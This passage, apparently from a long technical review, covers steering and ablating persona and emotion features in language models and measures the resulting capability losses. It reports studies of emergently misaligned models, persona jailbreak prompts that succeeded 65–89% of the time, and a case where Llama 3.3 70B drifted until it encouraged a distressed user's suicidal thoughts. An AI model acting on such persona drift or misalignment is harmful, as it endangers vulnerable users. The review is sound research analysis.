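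Their remedy is to edit the components that produce the persona. They computed the persona direction at the input and output of every attention and MLP part, and found that it changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and stayed stable afterwards. An attention layer consists of parallel units called heads. The researchers scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona and the whole layer's contribution. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas.

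To check what these heads do, the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona and then zeroed the outputs of high-scoring heads, starting with the three in layer 20 and then moving to two other layers. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect on the persona.

Izawa and colleagues compared editing sites by the highest average trait score each reached with coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, editing the three attention heads reached 60.7, and the best edit to the residual stream reached 29.6. The heads were the best site in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Llama's three exceptions all involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination. When amplifying these traits, editing the residual stream also sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than editing the heads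 did. The researchers infer that harmful traits partly share circuits with factual reasoning and instruction following.

The remedy doesn't really avoid the residual stream. If researchers add $\alpha v_i$ to the output of head $i$, the model multiplies it by that head's output weights $W_i^O$ and adds the result to the stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_i W_i^O$$

This is still steering, but along a direction that only the chosen heads can write to. The improvement therefore suggests that some of the usual damage comes from imprecise directions rather than from changing the persona itself. The same benefit may be harder to get in bigger models such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, where Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers.

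### How an edit does harm

The most obvious cause of damage is the size of the edit, since a large edit gives later layers activations unlike those they were trained on. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that a steered activation almost never matches one that a real prompt could produce. This applies even to mild edits that leave the text fluent, so a mismatch alone can't be enough to ruin a reply, and the damage must also depend on how far the steered activation is from those that real prompts produce.

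*Why Steering Works* (2026) models this with a factor that shrinks as steering carries an activation away from its usual range. For a positive steering strength $m$, the factor is

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

where $m_+$ is a strength at which the activation lies within the usual range, and $L_+$ and $p_+$ set how quickly things deteriorate beyond it. With invented values of $m_+ = 1$, $L_+ = 4$ and $p_+ = 1$, the factor is 1 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 3 and 0.2 at strength 5. Negative strengths have their own constants, so the model can accommodate the asymmetry that Izawa and colleagues observed. The formula is an assumption chosen to capture the general pattern, and real declines can be steeper. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B, all 313 replies were coherent at strength 1,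 63 at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5.

There may be no single safe steering strength, even for one model and one trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength needed could vary between inputs, so a setting that barely affects one reply might badly degrade another.

Two edits of equal size can also do different amounts of harm. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a shift along those high-variation directions is likely to disturb more of the model's computation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) estimates how far an edit unintentionally shifts activations along other directions. Across six benchmarks on Qwen2.5 14B, larger estimated shifts went with lower accuracy, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found related evidence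 in reinforcement learning. In training runs that later collapsed, the changes in activations had begun to spread into the main shared directions before scores fell, whereas effective steering directions lay mostly outside them.

A trait direction can accidentally include variation that isn't specific to the trait, so Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main directions of variation in neutral text from their trait directions.

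The damage also depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) are edited. Most steering edits every token the model writes. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains why the effects can compound. The model stores information about each token and uses it to write later ones, so each new token receives its own edit on top of the influence of earlier edits. The paper instead proposes editing the stored information once, after the model has read the prompt.

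*VERS* (2026) shows that sparse edits can do little harm. The edits added a vector of the same magnitude as the activation to Qwen3 1.7B, but only at paragraph breaks in the model's written reasoning. With random vectors, accuracy on two sets of math problems changed by between −0.2 and +0.35 points, presumably because a random vector barely overlaps with the directions the model uses.

A vector that suppresses self-doubt removed about 90% of the paragraphs expressing it, such as those beginning with "Wait". It also lowered accuracy by 0.78 points on easy problems and 3.05 points on a harder set. Random vectors of the same length barely lowered accuracy on the same problems, so most of this loss seems specific to the doubt direction. On competition problems, the loss ranged from 3.2 to 7.0 points across four model sizes. Losses were larger on harder problems, presumably because second thoughts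 are more useful when the first answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Side effects on other behaviours

An edit also changes the input to every later layer, so it can have effects its designers did not intend. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered one behaviour at a time, only at strengths that did not make the text degenerate, and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours.

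Steering one behaviour changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects come from the learned directions rather than from disturbance in general.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which replies became either more elaborate or more terse. An edit aimed at some quite different trait could therefore change how much a model explains. That might affect its score on any test where it has to reason in writing, even if the trait has nothing to do with reasoning. (Ong and colleagues scored manners of responding, not accuracy, so they did not test this.)

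The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. One reason is that similarity is symmetric and side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by estimating how later layers transform an edit. They fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts later activations from earlier ones in ordinary text, and a probe $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ in the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ is then

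$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

For the largest predicted effects, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. In the earlier two-number example, overlap alone determined the loss, but in a real model the several layers in between also affect it. Finding little overlap between a warmth direction and a reasoning direction is therefore weak evidence that removing warmth is safe.

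### Reading a score after an edit

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested whether protecting some benchmarks protects others. Raj steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 56 combinations, he chose the most effective strength that kept losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within a fixed limit, then retested it on new questions. With a three-point limit, 55 combinations had a strength that qualified, and 40 of those still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a one-point limit, only 9 of 24 did, although Raj notes that his cautious statistical criterion may explain some of the failures.

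The edits chosen under the three-point budget lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K problems, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result. Still, a model can keep its multiple-choice scores while getting worse at arithmetic that takes several written steps.

Multiple-choice results can also be misleading about whether an edit changed the trait. Raj steered the models towards and away from hallucination. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, 7 of 8 edits moved the answers in the intended direction. But in free text, steering in either direction raised the hallucination score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

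Averages for generated text may leave out the worst replies. Raj compared replies in sets of three (one steered in each direction and one unsteered) and excluded 12 of the 288 sets because at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), the judge model declined to rate any replies at some of the strongest settings. Researchers who drop such cases should report how many, because a reply that never ends is a failure of coherence.

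The effect on long conversations is harder to predict from these results. Each reply becomes part of the input to the next, so a small loss of coherence could grow. But *VERS* found that suppression of doubt was as strong at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first, and that earlier edits barely affected later tokens. It edited only at paragraph breaks in mathematical reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about a chat in which every token is steered and the user keeps responding. Developers have to test a less emotional chatbot over many turns to know whether it can still hold a conversation.

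## Editing persona features

Several research teams have edited a language model's persona features and then tested its general capabilities. In many of these experiments, the scores did not fall much. But the edit often did very little while the model answered the test questions, or it removed a bad persona that the researchers had just trained into the model. These results are weaker evidence about removing a trait that a chatbot has had all along, such as warmth.

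### How researchers extract a persona vector

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced an automated way to find the persona vector for a trait from only a plain-language description. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and describes its steps. A language model first writes five pairs of instructions, forty questions that should bring the trait out, and a guide for scoring the answers. In each pair, one instruction asks for the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study then answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The researchers take the usual difference between the average activations for the two kinds, and keep the vector from the layer where steering works best. They use the remaining questions to check that adding the vector strengthens the trait.

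Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so differences in topic mostly cancel out, but differences in style that accompany the trait remain. For example, if a model writes longer replies when told to flatter the user, the sycophancy vector will partly represent length.

Feng and colleagues measured how much of a trait each steering strength adds or removes, using vectors from Qwen2.5 7B and a judge model that rated each trait from 0 to 100.

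| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 | Strength +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |

The unedited model scores near the top of the scale for compassion, and subtracting one unit of the vector lowers its score only to 71.8. An edit of the same strength halves the score for being outgoing. Removing most of a chatbot's compassion would therefore take a stronger edit, and stronger edits tend to do more damage regardless of their direction.

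### Subtracting a vector after training, or adding it during training

Runjin Chen's team wanted to undo unwanted character changes caused by fine-tuning. They built training sets that make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. One set consisted of math problems with wrong answers, and a model trained on it picked up all three traits.

Subtracting the matching persona vector while running the fine-tuned model reduced the traits but also lowered MMLU scores. The team then tried preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. They report that this limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

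Adding evil during fine-tuning should produce a less evil model, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model's activations measure 1 along the evil direction, and the training examples are easiest to imitate at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the researchers add 4 themselves, the weights don't need to change, and the measurement drops back to 1 when the researchers stop. If they subtract 4 instead, the weights have to supply 8 to reach 5, and the measurement is 9 once the subtraction ends.

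Drake and Eberstadt (2026) observed something like that last case in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on harmful medical advice, 24.2% of its replies to general questions were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to human interests. When they steered the model away from the misaligned persona during the same training, the figure rose to 49.7%. Steering with random directions of equal length left it at or below the rate without steering in all three repetitions. Subtracting a trait during training could therefore leave a model with more of it.

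In an online discussion of the persona vectors paper, a reader disputed the claim of little or no loss. According to the reader, a strength of 1.0 reduced the score for evil from about 90 to about 50, but also cut MMLU accuracy from about 58% to about 50%. That is a large loss for removing less than half of a trait. The reader did not specify whether these numbers describe subtraction after training or preventative steering. Runjin Chen's team already reports a loss on MMLU for subtraction after training, so the numbers would contradict the team's claim only if they describe preventative steering.

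One of the researchers described a preliminary experiment in another online exchange. Fine-tuning a model on correct medical advice lowered its MMLU score from 72.4% to 68.8%, but when the team added the evil vector throughout the same training, at a strength of 3.0, the score was 72.3%. Both versions learned the medical material equally well, cutting their rate of mistaken advice from 12% to 4%. For that vector and dataset, then, strong steering during training caused no detectable drop in MMLU. If the reader's 58% comes from the same model, fine-tuning on the harmful examples had already lowered the score by about 14 points before any steering, more than the steering itself did.

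Drake and Eberstadt also tried inoculation, a related method in which the model is openly told during training to produce the bad behaviour, so that it can imitate the examples without changing its character. In a model trained on insecure code, misaligned replies fell from 4.75% to zero. Coherence rose from 65% to 87%, apparently because the persona was kept out.

These results are encouraging for developers who want to fine-tune a model safely, but they are weaker evidence about whether traits can be separated from capabilities. After preventative steering, the model runs without any edit, so its MMLU score does not reflect any damage from active steering. The evil trait was also new, and the original model scored 72.4% on MMLU without it, so the model did not need the trait to answer the questions. A model that has been warm or sycophantic throughout its post-training might be different,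 because its later training took place with those traits present.

MMLU is also not very sensitive to lost capability. Izawa and colleagues found that scores barely changed under steering strong enough to make free text incoherent. A drop in MMLU after subtraction is therefore more informative than an unchanged score after preventative steering.

### Keeping a model in its assistant persona

Lu and colleagues tried to keep models in their existing persona. They computed a direction, the Assistant Axis, by subtracting a model's average activation over all the roles it fully adopted from its average activation when it answers as itself. This direction is close to the main axis of their persona map, with a similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

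The researchers wanted to prevent what they call persona drift. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with coding or writing kept models near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, moved them away from it. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Moving away from the assistant end isn't always harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful replies.

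Ordinary steering would push every activation towards the assistant by the same amount. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum, using an operation they call activation capping:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum. The edit raises the reading $h \cdot v$ to $\tau$ if it is below $\tau$. Otherwise, the second factor is zero and nothing changes. For example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$, the activation $(0.5, 4)$ becomes $(2, 4)$, while $(3, 4)$ stays the same.

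To choose $\tau$, the researchers took readings from 912,000 replies that each model had written as itself or in another role. Of the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these readings, the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The safety test used 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, such prompts worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. To test capability, Lu and colleagues used 541 problems from IFEval, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench. They chose EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's emotional skills. They report no loss of performance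 at the best settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. The cap was active at every token, including those in the question.

The selection procedure makes this result look somewhat better than it is. The researchers added up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also used the same benchmarks to choose the settings and to report the outcome, which favours settings that did well by chance.

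A bigger limitation is that the cap may rarely have had much effect during these tests. Technical questions and clearly defined tasks keep a model near the assistant end, and GSM8K consists almost entirely of these. (The cap can still affect some normal replies, because the 25th percentile is close to the assistant's own average.) The scores suggest that a model can still do arithmetic when it is much less free to adopt other personas, but they don't show whether it could do so without the assistant persona.

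Steering in the opposite direction comes closer to removing that persona. Under moderate steering, models told to act as professionals stopped identifying as AI systems. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering eventually degraded the text. The four benchmark results are for the cap, so they don't show how capable these replacement characters are, though one like Alex Carter might still be good at debugging.

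The map also suggests that removing warmth would affect some models more than others. In Llama, the traits closest to the default assistant include patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive. In Gemma, they include calm, methodical and conscientious. Removing warmth from Llama could therefore move it away from its assistant persona as a whole, which may have side effects, while the same edit might not move Gemma.

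### Removing a misaligned persona and restoring a helpful one

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on harmful medical advice until 21.4% of its replies to general questions were misaligned, then ablated the direction of its misaligned persona. Ablating it in the group of layers where this had the most effect lowered the rate to 9.8%, with about the same share of coherent replies as before. A random ablation, matched for coherence, left the rate near 22%. In a more demanding control, they took the misaligned-persona direction from a model trained on insecure code and ablated it in the medical-advice model. The rate again stayed near 22%, so the effect was specific to the model's own persona.

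Ablating the direction in every layer reduced the rate of misaligned replies further, to 3.1%, but made the model less coherent. Part of the extra reduction may come from this loss of coherence, because a reply counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Turning a malicious answer into nonsense would therefore lower the rate.

The check on side effects in this experiment was a judge model's coherence rating, which would catch garbled text but could easily miss a decline in arithmetic or coding. Also, as with the evil vector, fine-tuning had just brought out the persona, so losing it mostly returned the model to an earlier state.

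OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the complementary experiment of restoring a persona that bad training had weakened. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's activations down into two million features, many of which people can recognise. After fine-tuning versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, they took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen the most and strengthened them one at a time.

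Restoring several of these features made the model behave well again. Most of the ten strongest were connected with answering questions or giving advice, including one that was active on sympathetic advice from peers. Another of the ten was active on news of deaths and expressions of deep remorse. The most effective feature was active on instructional text typical of ChatGPT, and most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Restoring any of the other effective features raised incoherence.

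Every feature was steered with the same strength, so strength alone can't explain why steering one of them did no visible harm. A likely reason is that steering this feature returned the model to the state in which it normally writes replies, whereas steering the others moved it into less familiar states. That would fit the finding by Izawa and colleagues that steering towards an unusual persona reduces coherence more than steering back to neutral.

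The researchers weakened these helpful features in the original, well-behaved model, which is a more relevant test for trait removal. For many of them, this did little to make the model misaligned. Strengthening features for misaligned personas created misalignment, and weakening them reduced it. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned features drive bad behaviour and the helpful ones protect against it. If so, weakening a feature for sympathy might do no harm by itself, but leave the model with less protection if later training pushes it towards a malicious persona.

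Weakening the main assistant feature changed the model's style. Another model described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", and those produced by strengthening the feature as clear, neutral and practical. The whimsical answers resemble the theatrical characters that Lu and colleagues found at the far end of their axis. A whimsical model might well do worse on IFEval, which tests how exactly a model follows instructions, but OpenAI's post reports only on misalignment and incoherence.

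### Big Five traits and six benchmarks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested capability much more broadly in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* and found large effects. They used the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each dimension, they looked for neurons (single units in the model's MLP layers) that are active more often in text showing a high level of the trait than in text showing a low level, or the reverse. They gave the model a trait by raising the activity of one group and suppressing the other. This produced ten personas, one high and one low for each dimension.

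One study compared each persona with the unedited model on six benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, GPQA (very hard science questions), BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about written stories). In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personas raised the average IFEval score, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but lowered the BBH score. Low extraversion caused the largest drop on BBH, an average of 39.5 points, from about 62% to about 22%.

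On both benchmarks, opposite personas moved the scores in the same direction, which is hard to explain as an effect of personality on cognition, as Chen and colleagues interpret these shifts. If extraversion helped a model reason, making the model more extraverted should not have lowered its BBH score. The simplest explanation is that the edit itself disrupts reasoning, whichever neurons it targets. Chen and colleagues could have confirmed this by editing random neurons, but they tested only the unedited model and the ten personas.

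The gains on IFEval may not reflect a better understanding of instructions. Without edits, Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.6% and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 41.4%. The larger model should follow instructions better, so something else, such as the format of the answers, may have lowered the scores. Any edit that happened to change the format could then raise the score without improving the model's understanding.

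The unedited models scored between 23% and 31% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of ability. The smallest Qwen model even beat the 7-billion-parameter one. Chen and colleagues found that persona effects on GPQA differed between models and suggest that each model organises expert knowledge differently, but scores this close to guessing would vary between models anyway.

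Comparing the high and low versions of each trait is more informative, because any damage common to both cancels out. The table gives the average difference between the two versions across models and benchmarks, and how often the difference had the same sign as that average.

| Trait | Average gap between high and low | Gaps in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 12.0 points | 90.5% |
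| Extraversion | 11.7 points | 90.5% |
| Agreeableness | 8.1 points | 73.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 6.3 points | 88.1% |
| Neuroticism | 4.0 points | 57.1% |

The high version did better on average for every trait except neuroticism. Agreeableness is the closest of the five traits to warmth, and the agreeable model scored about 8 points higher than the disagreeable one. Neuroticism is the closest to expressed distress, and it had the smallest and least consistent effect, with gaps in the usual direction only slightly more than half the time. This weakly suggests that warmth matters more for test scores than distress does. However, the two versions of a trait may involve different numbers of neurons, so the low version could score worse simply because it is the larger edit. Making a model disagreeable also reverses its warmth rather than removing it, which could do more harm.

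The gaps went in the same direction as findings about people in 14 of 19 comparisons. For example, people who are more open tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and the more open models usually scored higher too. We would expect this if changing the network's persona makes it portray a less able character, since it learned from human text which sorts of people do well at such tasks. Chance alone would produce 14 or more matches about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because they share models and neurons.

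The effects also depended on model size. In the Qwen family, losses on BBH and GSM8K were greatest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effect on IFEval stayed strong. Reasoning may be more separate from these neurons in larger models, or the same settings may edit a larger network less strongly. Either way, a loss measured in a 7-billion-parameter model does not reliably predict the loss in a much larger one.

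Feng and colleagues worked with the same five dimensions and found almost no effect on capability. Before each reply, their system, PERSONA-FLOW, sets the strength of each trait to suit the situation, on a scale from −2 to +2, and then adds the matching vectors.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with PERSONA-FLOW | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA with PERSONA-FLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
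| Qwen 4B | 66% | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 53% | 53% |

MMLU scores stayed steady because the system hardly steered the model on those questions. Feng and colleagues note that it predicted values near zero for them, and it ignores any value between −0.5 and 0.5, so for most questions the "steered" model was presumably identical to the ordinary one. This is sensible engineering, since answering a chemistry question doesn't require a personality edit, but it means the steady scores are little evidence that persona features can be separated from general capabilities. On TruthfulQA the system did add a vector for dependability, but the model was already highly dependable.

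The conversation tests are better evidence because the vectors were active during them. Feng and colleagues gave six models 800 scenarios in which a character's mood changes over several turns, such as a food truck owner who becomes overwhelmed. A judge model compared steered and unsteered replies for depth and relevance, and chose the steered ones 48% to 61% of the time, so they were about as informative as the ordinary ones, or slightly more so. But the vectors were meant for playing characters, and these conversations did not require difficult reasoning.

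### Whether personality and reasoning are orthogonal

Two directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles, which means their dot product is zero. In the two-number example from the first section, ablating a trait direction had no effect on a capability orthogonal to it. If personality as a whole were orthogonal to reasoning, developers could edit a chatbot's character without affecting its reasoning. Wang (2025) claims to have shown this orthogonality in *The Geometry of Persona*, and describes personality as a module that developers can add or remove mathematically.

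Wang trained an encoder, built from the small model Qwen2.5 0.5B, to predict a fictional character's Big Five scores from short passages of the character's lines. The scores it was trained to match came from another language model. The mean squared error was 0.0113, which Wang presents as accuracy of about 99%. Its square root gives a typical error of about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the encoder can recognise personality in text, but the experiments did not measure reasoning.

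Wang also plotted the encoder's representations of 1,000 character samples in two dimensions and observed that characters with similar levels of openness lie close together. There are no reasoning problems in the plot, so it can't show that personality lies apart from reasoning. The part of the system that really is orthogonal is the set of five trait directions, and that is because the training procedure penalised any overlap between them:

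$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert W^{\top} W - I \rVert^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the trait directions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when every direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the other four. Wang therefore imposed the orthogonality between the trait directions.

The paper's closest thing to a capability test is a chart of how villainous and how "sane" the model's text was at different layers and steering strengths. At some settings in the middle layers, the model wrote as a convincing villain and remained coherent. Wang mentions negligible losses on intelligence benchmarks but reports no scores. Even a proper measurement showing that the directions were at right angles would not have settled whether the edit affects capabilities, because Ong and colleagues found that the layers after an edit can turn one direction into another.

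Trait vectors overlap unless researchers deliberately separate them. Feng and colleagues call their vectors approximately orthogonal, but the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in partly the same direction, presumably because anxious people in ordinary text are often distracted or clumsy. Subtracting nervousness might therefore make a model slightly more careful. If so, editing an emotional trait could change test scores by also changing another trait that matters more for the task.

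But overlap is easy to overestimate. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misaligned personas that emerged from four kinds of harmful training data. The directions from risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had a similarity of 0.57. Most activations in a language model vary along a few shared directions, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. After the researchers corrected for this, the similarity fell to 0.04. The strongest remaining overlap, between insecure code and bad medical advice, was 0.27. A reported overlap between a persona and a capability would need the same correction before it could be treated as a sign of entanglement.

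Personas also overlap in a model's weights. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, searched Llama 2 13B for the weights that matter most to each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by how active its input is in text from that type, then kept the highest-scoring weights and switched off the rest. The remaining subnetwork often took on the intended personality without any training.

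The subnetworks for opposite types were almost identical. Those for introverts and extraverts differed in 1.34% of the weights, and the figure was 0.75% for types that differ in how they take in information. Some neighbouring types stayed so entangled that the model could not switch between them. These results fit the hypothesis that different personas share most of their circuits, but the overlap could also come from the method. Half of the score used to select weights is the weight's size, which is the same for every persona. The method would therefore select many of the same weights for any two personas, even if they used those weights quite differently.

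In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect personas with reasoning. They extracted persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, including an interpreter who restates the question, a planner, an explorer, a solver, a verifier, and an arbiter who commits to an answer. They then tracked how strongly four models' activations aligned with each vector as the models answered MMLU-Pro questions. On average, the interpreter was prominent at the start and the arbiter at the end, with the explorer and solver active in between.

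The eight vectors were far from independent. Herrmann and colleagues calculated their effective rank, which counts how many separate directions a set of vectors really covers:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the vectors' total variation along the $i$-th independent direction. Two directions with equal shares give $1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2$, whereas shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.2. Eight fully independent roles would have an effective rank of 8, but the four models had effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74. Herrmann and colleagues caution that some of the overlap could come from using the same template for all the instructions.

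Two checks suggest that the pattern isn't enough to show that reasoning consists of a series of personas. When another model labelled each paragraph of the written reasoning, its labels matched the most active vector better than a simple guess based on frequency in only two of the four models. The vectors' activity did predict whether an answer would be correct, but eight random directions predicted it about as well, so the information about success in the activations is evidently not specific to the persona vectors.

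Herrmann and colleagues also steered the models, strengthening or weakening particular personas where this seemed likely to help. On 504 questions, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.1% in one model, from 62.3% to 64.5% in another and from 44.4% to 48.8% in a third. In the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, it fell from 53.0% to 38.5%. The gains are small enough that they could be due to chance on a test of this size, but the loss is too large.

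The loss in Phi-4 could mean that its reasoning depends on these directions. It could also come from a badly chosen edit, since the researchers picked the layers and strengths using a different set of personas and edited Phi-4 more strongly than the other three models. Even if Phi-4 does depend on these directions, the personas are styles of problem-solving. Removing a direction for planning or checking work would plausibly hurt reasoning, but that would not show that removing a direction for kindness does too.

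## Editing emotion features

Researchers have strengthened, shifted and deleted emotion features in open models, but no known published experiment deletes a model's emotion directions and then tests it on mathematics, logic or coding. Some studies delete emotion features but measure only emotion or sentiment, while others measure reasoning after strengthening or weakening an emotion. Their results make it likely that emotion features influence reasoning and decisions, but don't show how well a model would reason without them.

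### How researchers find emotion directions

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for similar emotion directions in models that anyone can download. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues used Apertus-8B, whose weights, training data and code are public, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google. Each model wrote nine short stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. The researchers turned the stories into emotion directions using Sofroniew and colleagues' method for Claude, then looked for the axis along which the 171 directions differed most.

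In both models, this axis was close to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Positions along it correlated with human valence ratings at up to 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Gemma 2 27B that had no post-training, so the axis can't come from training a chatbot to be pleasant. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 in six Gemma 2 models.

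Arousal, or how intense and activated an emotion is, was harder to recover. When van der Ben and colleagues used Apertus's stories, the correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. An "arousal" direction may therefore depend a lot on the texts used to find it.

The models also represented valence at different depths. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked by layer 16 of 42 and then collapsed, while in Apertus it was near zero until layer 18 of 32. A developer who picked the wrong layer could ablate a direction that carries little emotion, see no loss on a reasoning test, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need emotion features. (van der Ben and colleagues did not steer or ablate anything, so their results don't show how the directions affect behaviour.)

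### Emotion circuits

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the components that produce each emotion, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the model 480 descriptions of everyday events, written without emotion words, and had it reply to each one six times, under instructions to express anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each version, they took the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average across the six versions of that event, to remove most of the information about the event itself. They then averaged the results for each emotion across events to get a direction for that emotion.

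The next step was to find the neurons that push activations along these directions. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activity $g_j$. Its contribution to an emotion direction $v$ is therefore

$$c_j = g_j\,(w_j \cdot v)$$

For example, a neuron with an activity of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in every layer by this contribution. For attention heads, they instead switched off one head at a time and measured how much the reading along the emotion direction fell.

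They then zeroed the top 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 neurons in each layer while the model, still instructed to express the emotion, processed new events. The emotion score, which adds up the readings along the emotion direction at every layer, fell sharply when they zeroed two to four neurons per layer (two per layer is 56 in the whole model), then levelled off as they zeroed more. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

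Wang and colleagues did not test the edited model on any general task, so the effect of removing those 56 neurons on abilities such as arithmetic is unknown. They also did not report whether the model's replies sounded less emotional. The emotion score is an internal measure, and the ablation applied only to the last token of the prompt, so the model may have restored the emotion while generating its reply.

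Part of the sharp fall is also due to how the researchers chose the neurons. The contributions $c_j$ add up to the layer's total push along the emotion direction, so removing the neurons with the largest contributions has to reduce that total. The informative finding is that so few neurons make up so much of it.

That finding may not hold for other models. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B, but their figures look different. The table gives the average change in emotion score across the six emotions.

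| Neurons zeroed per layer | Top-ranked emotion neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −143 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −214 | −0.4 |
| 8 | −298 | −0.8 |
| 32 | −472 | −3.1 |
| 128 | −632 | −9.8 |
| 512 | −807 | −41.7 |

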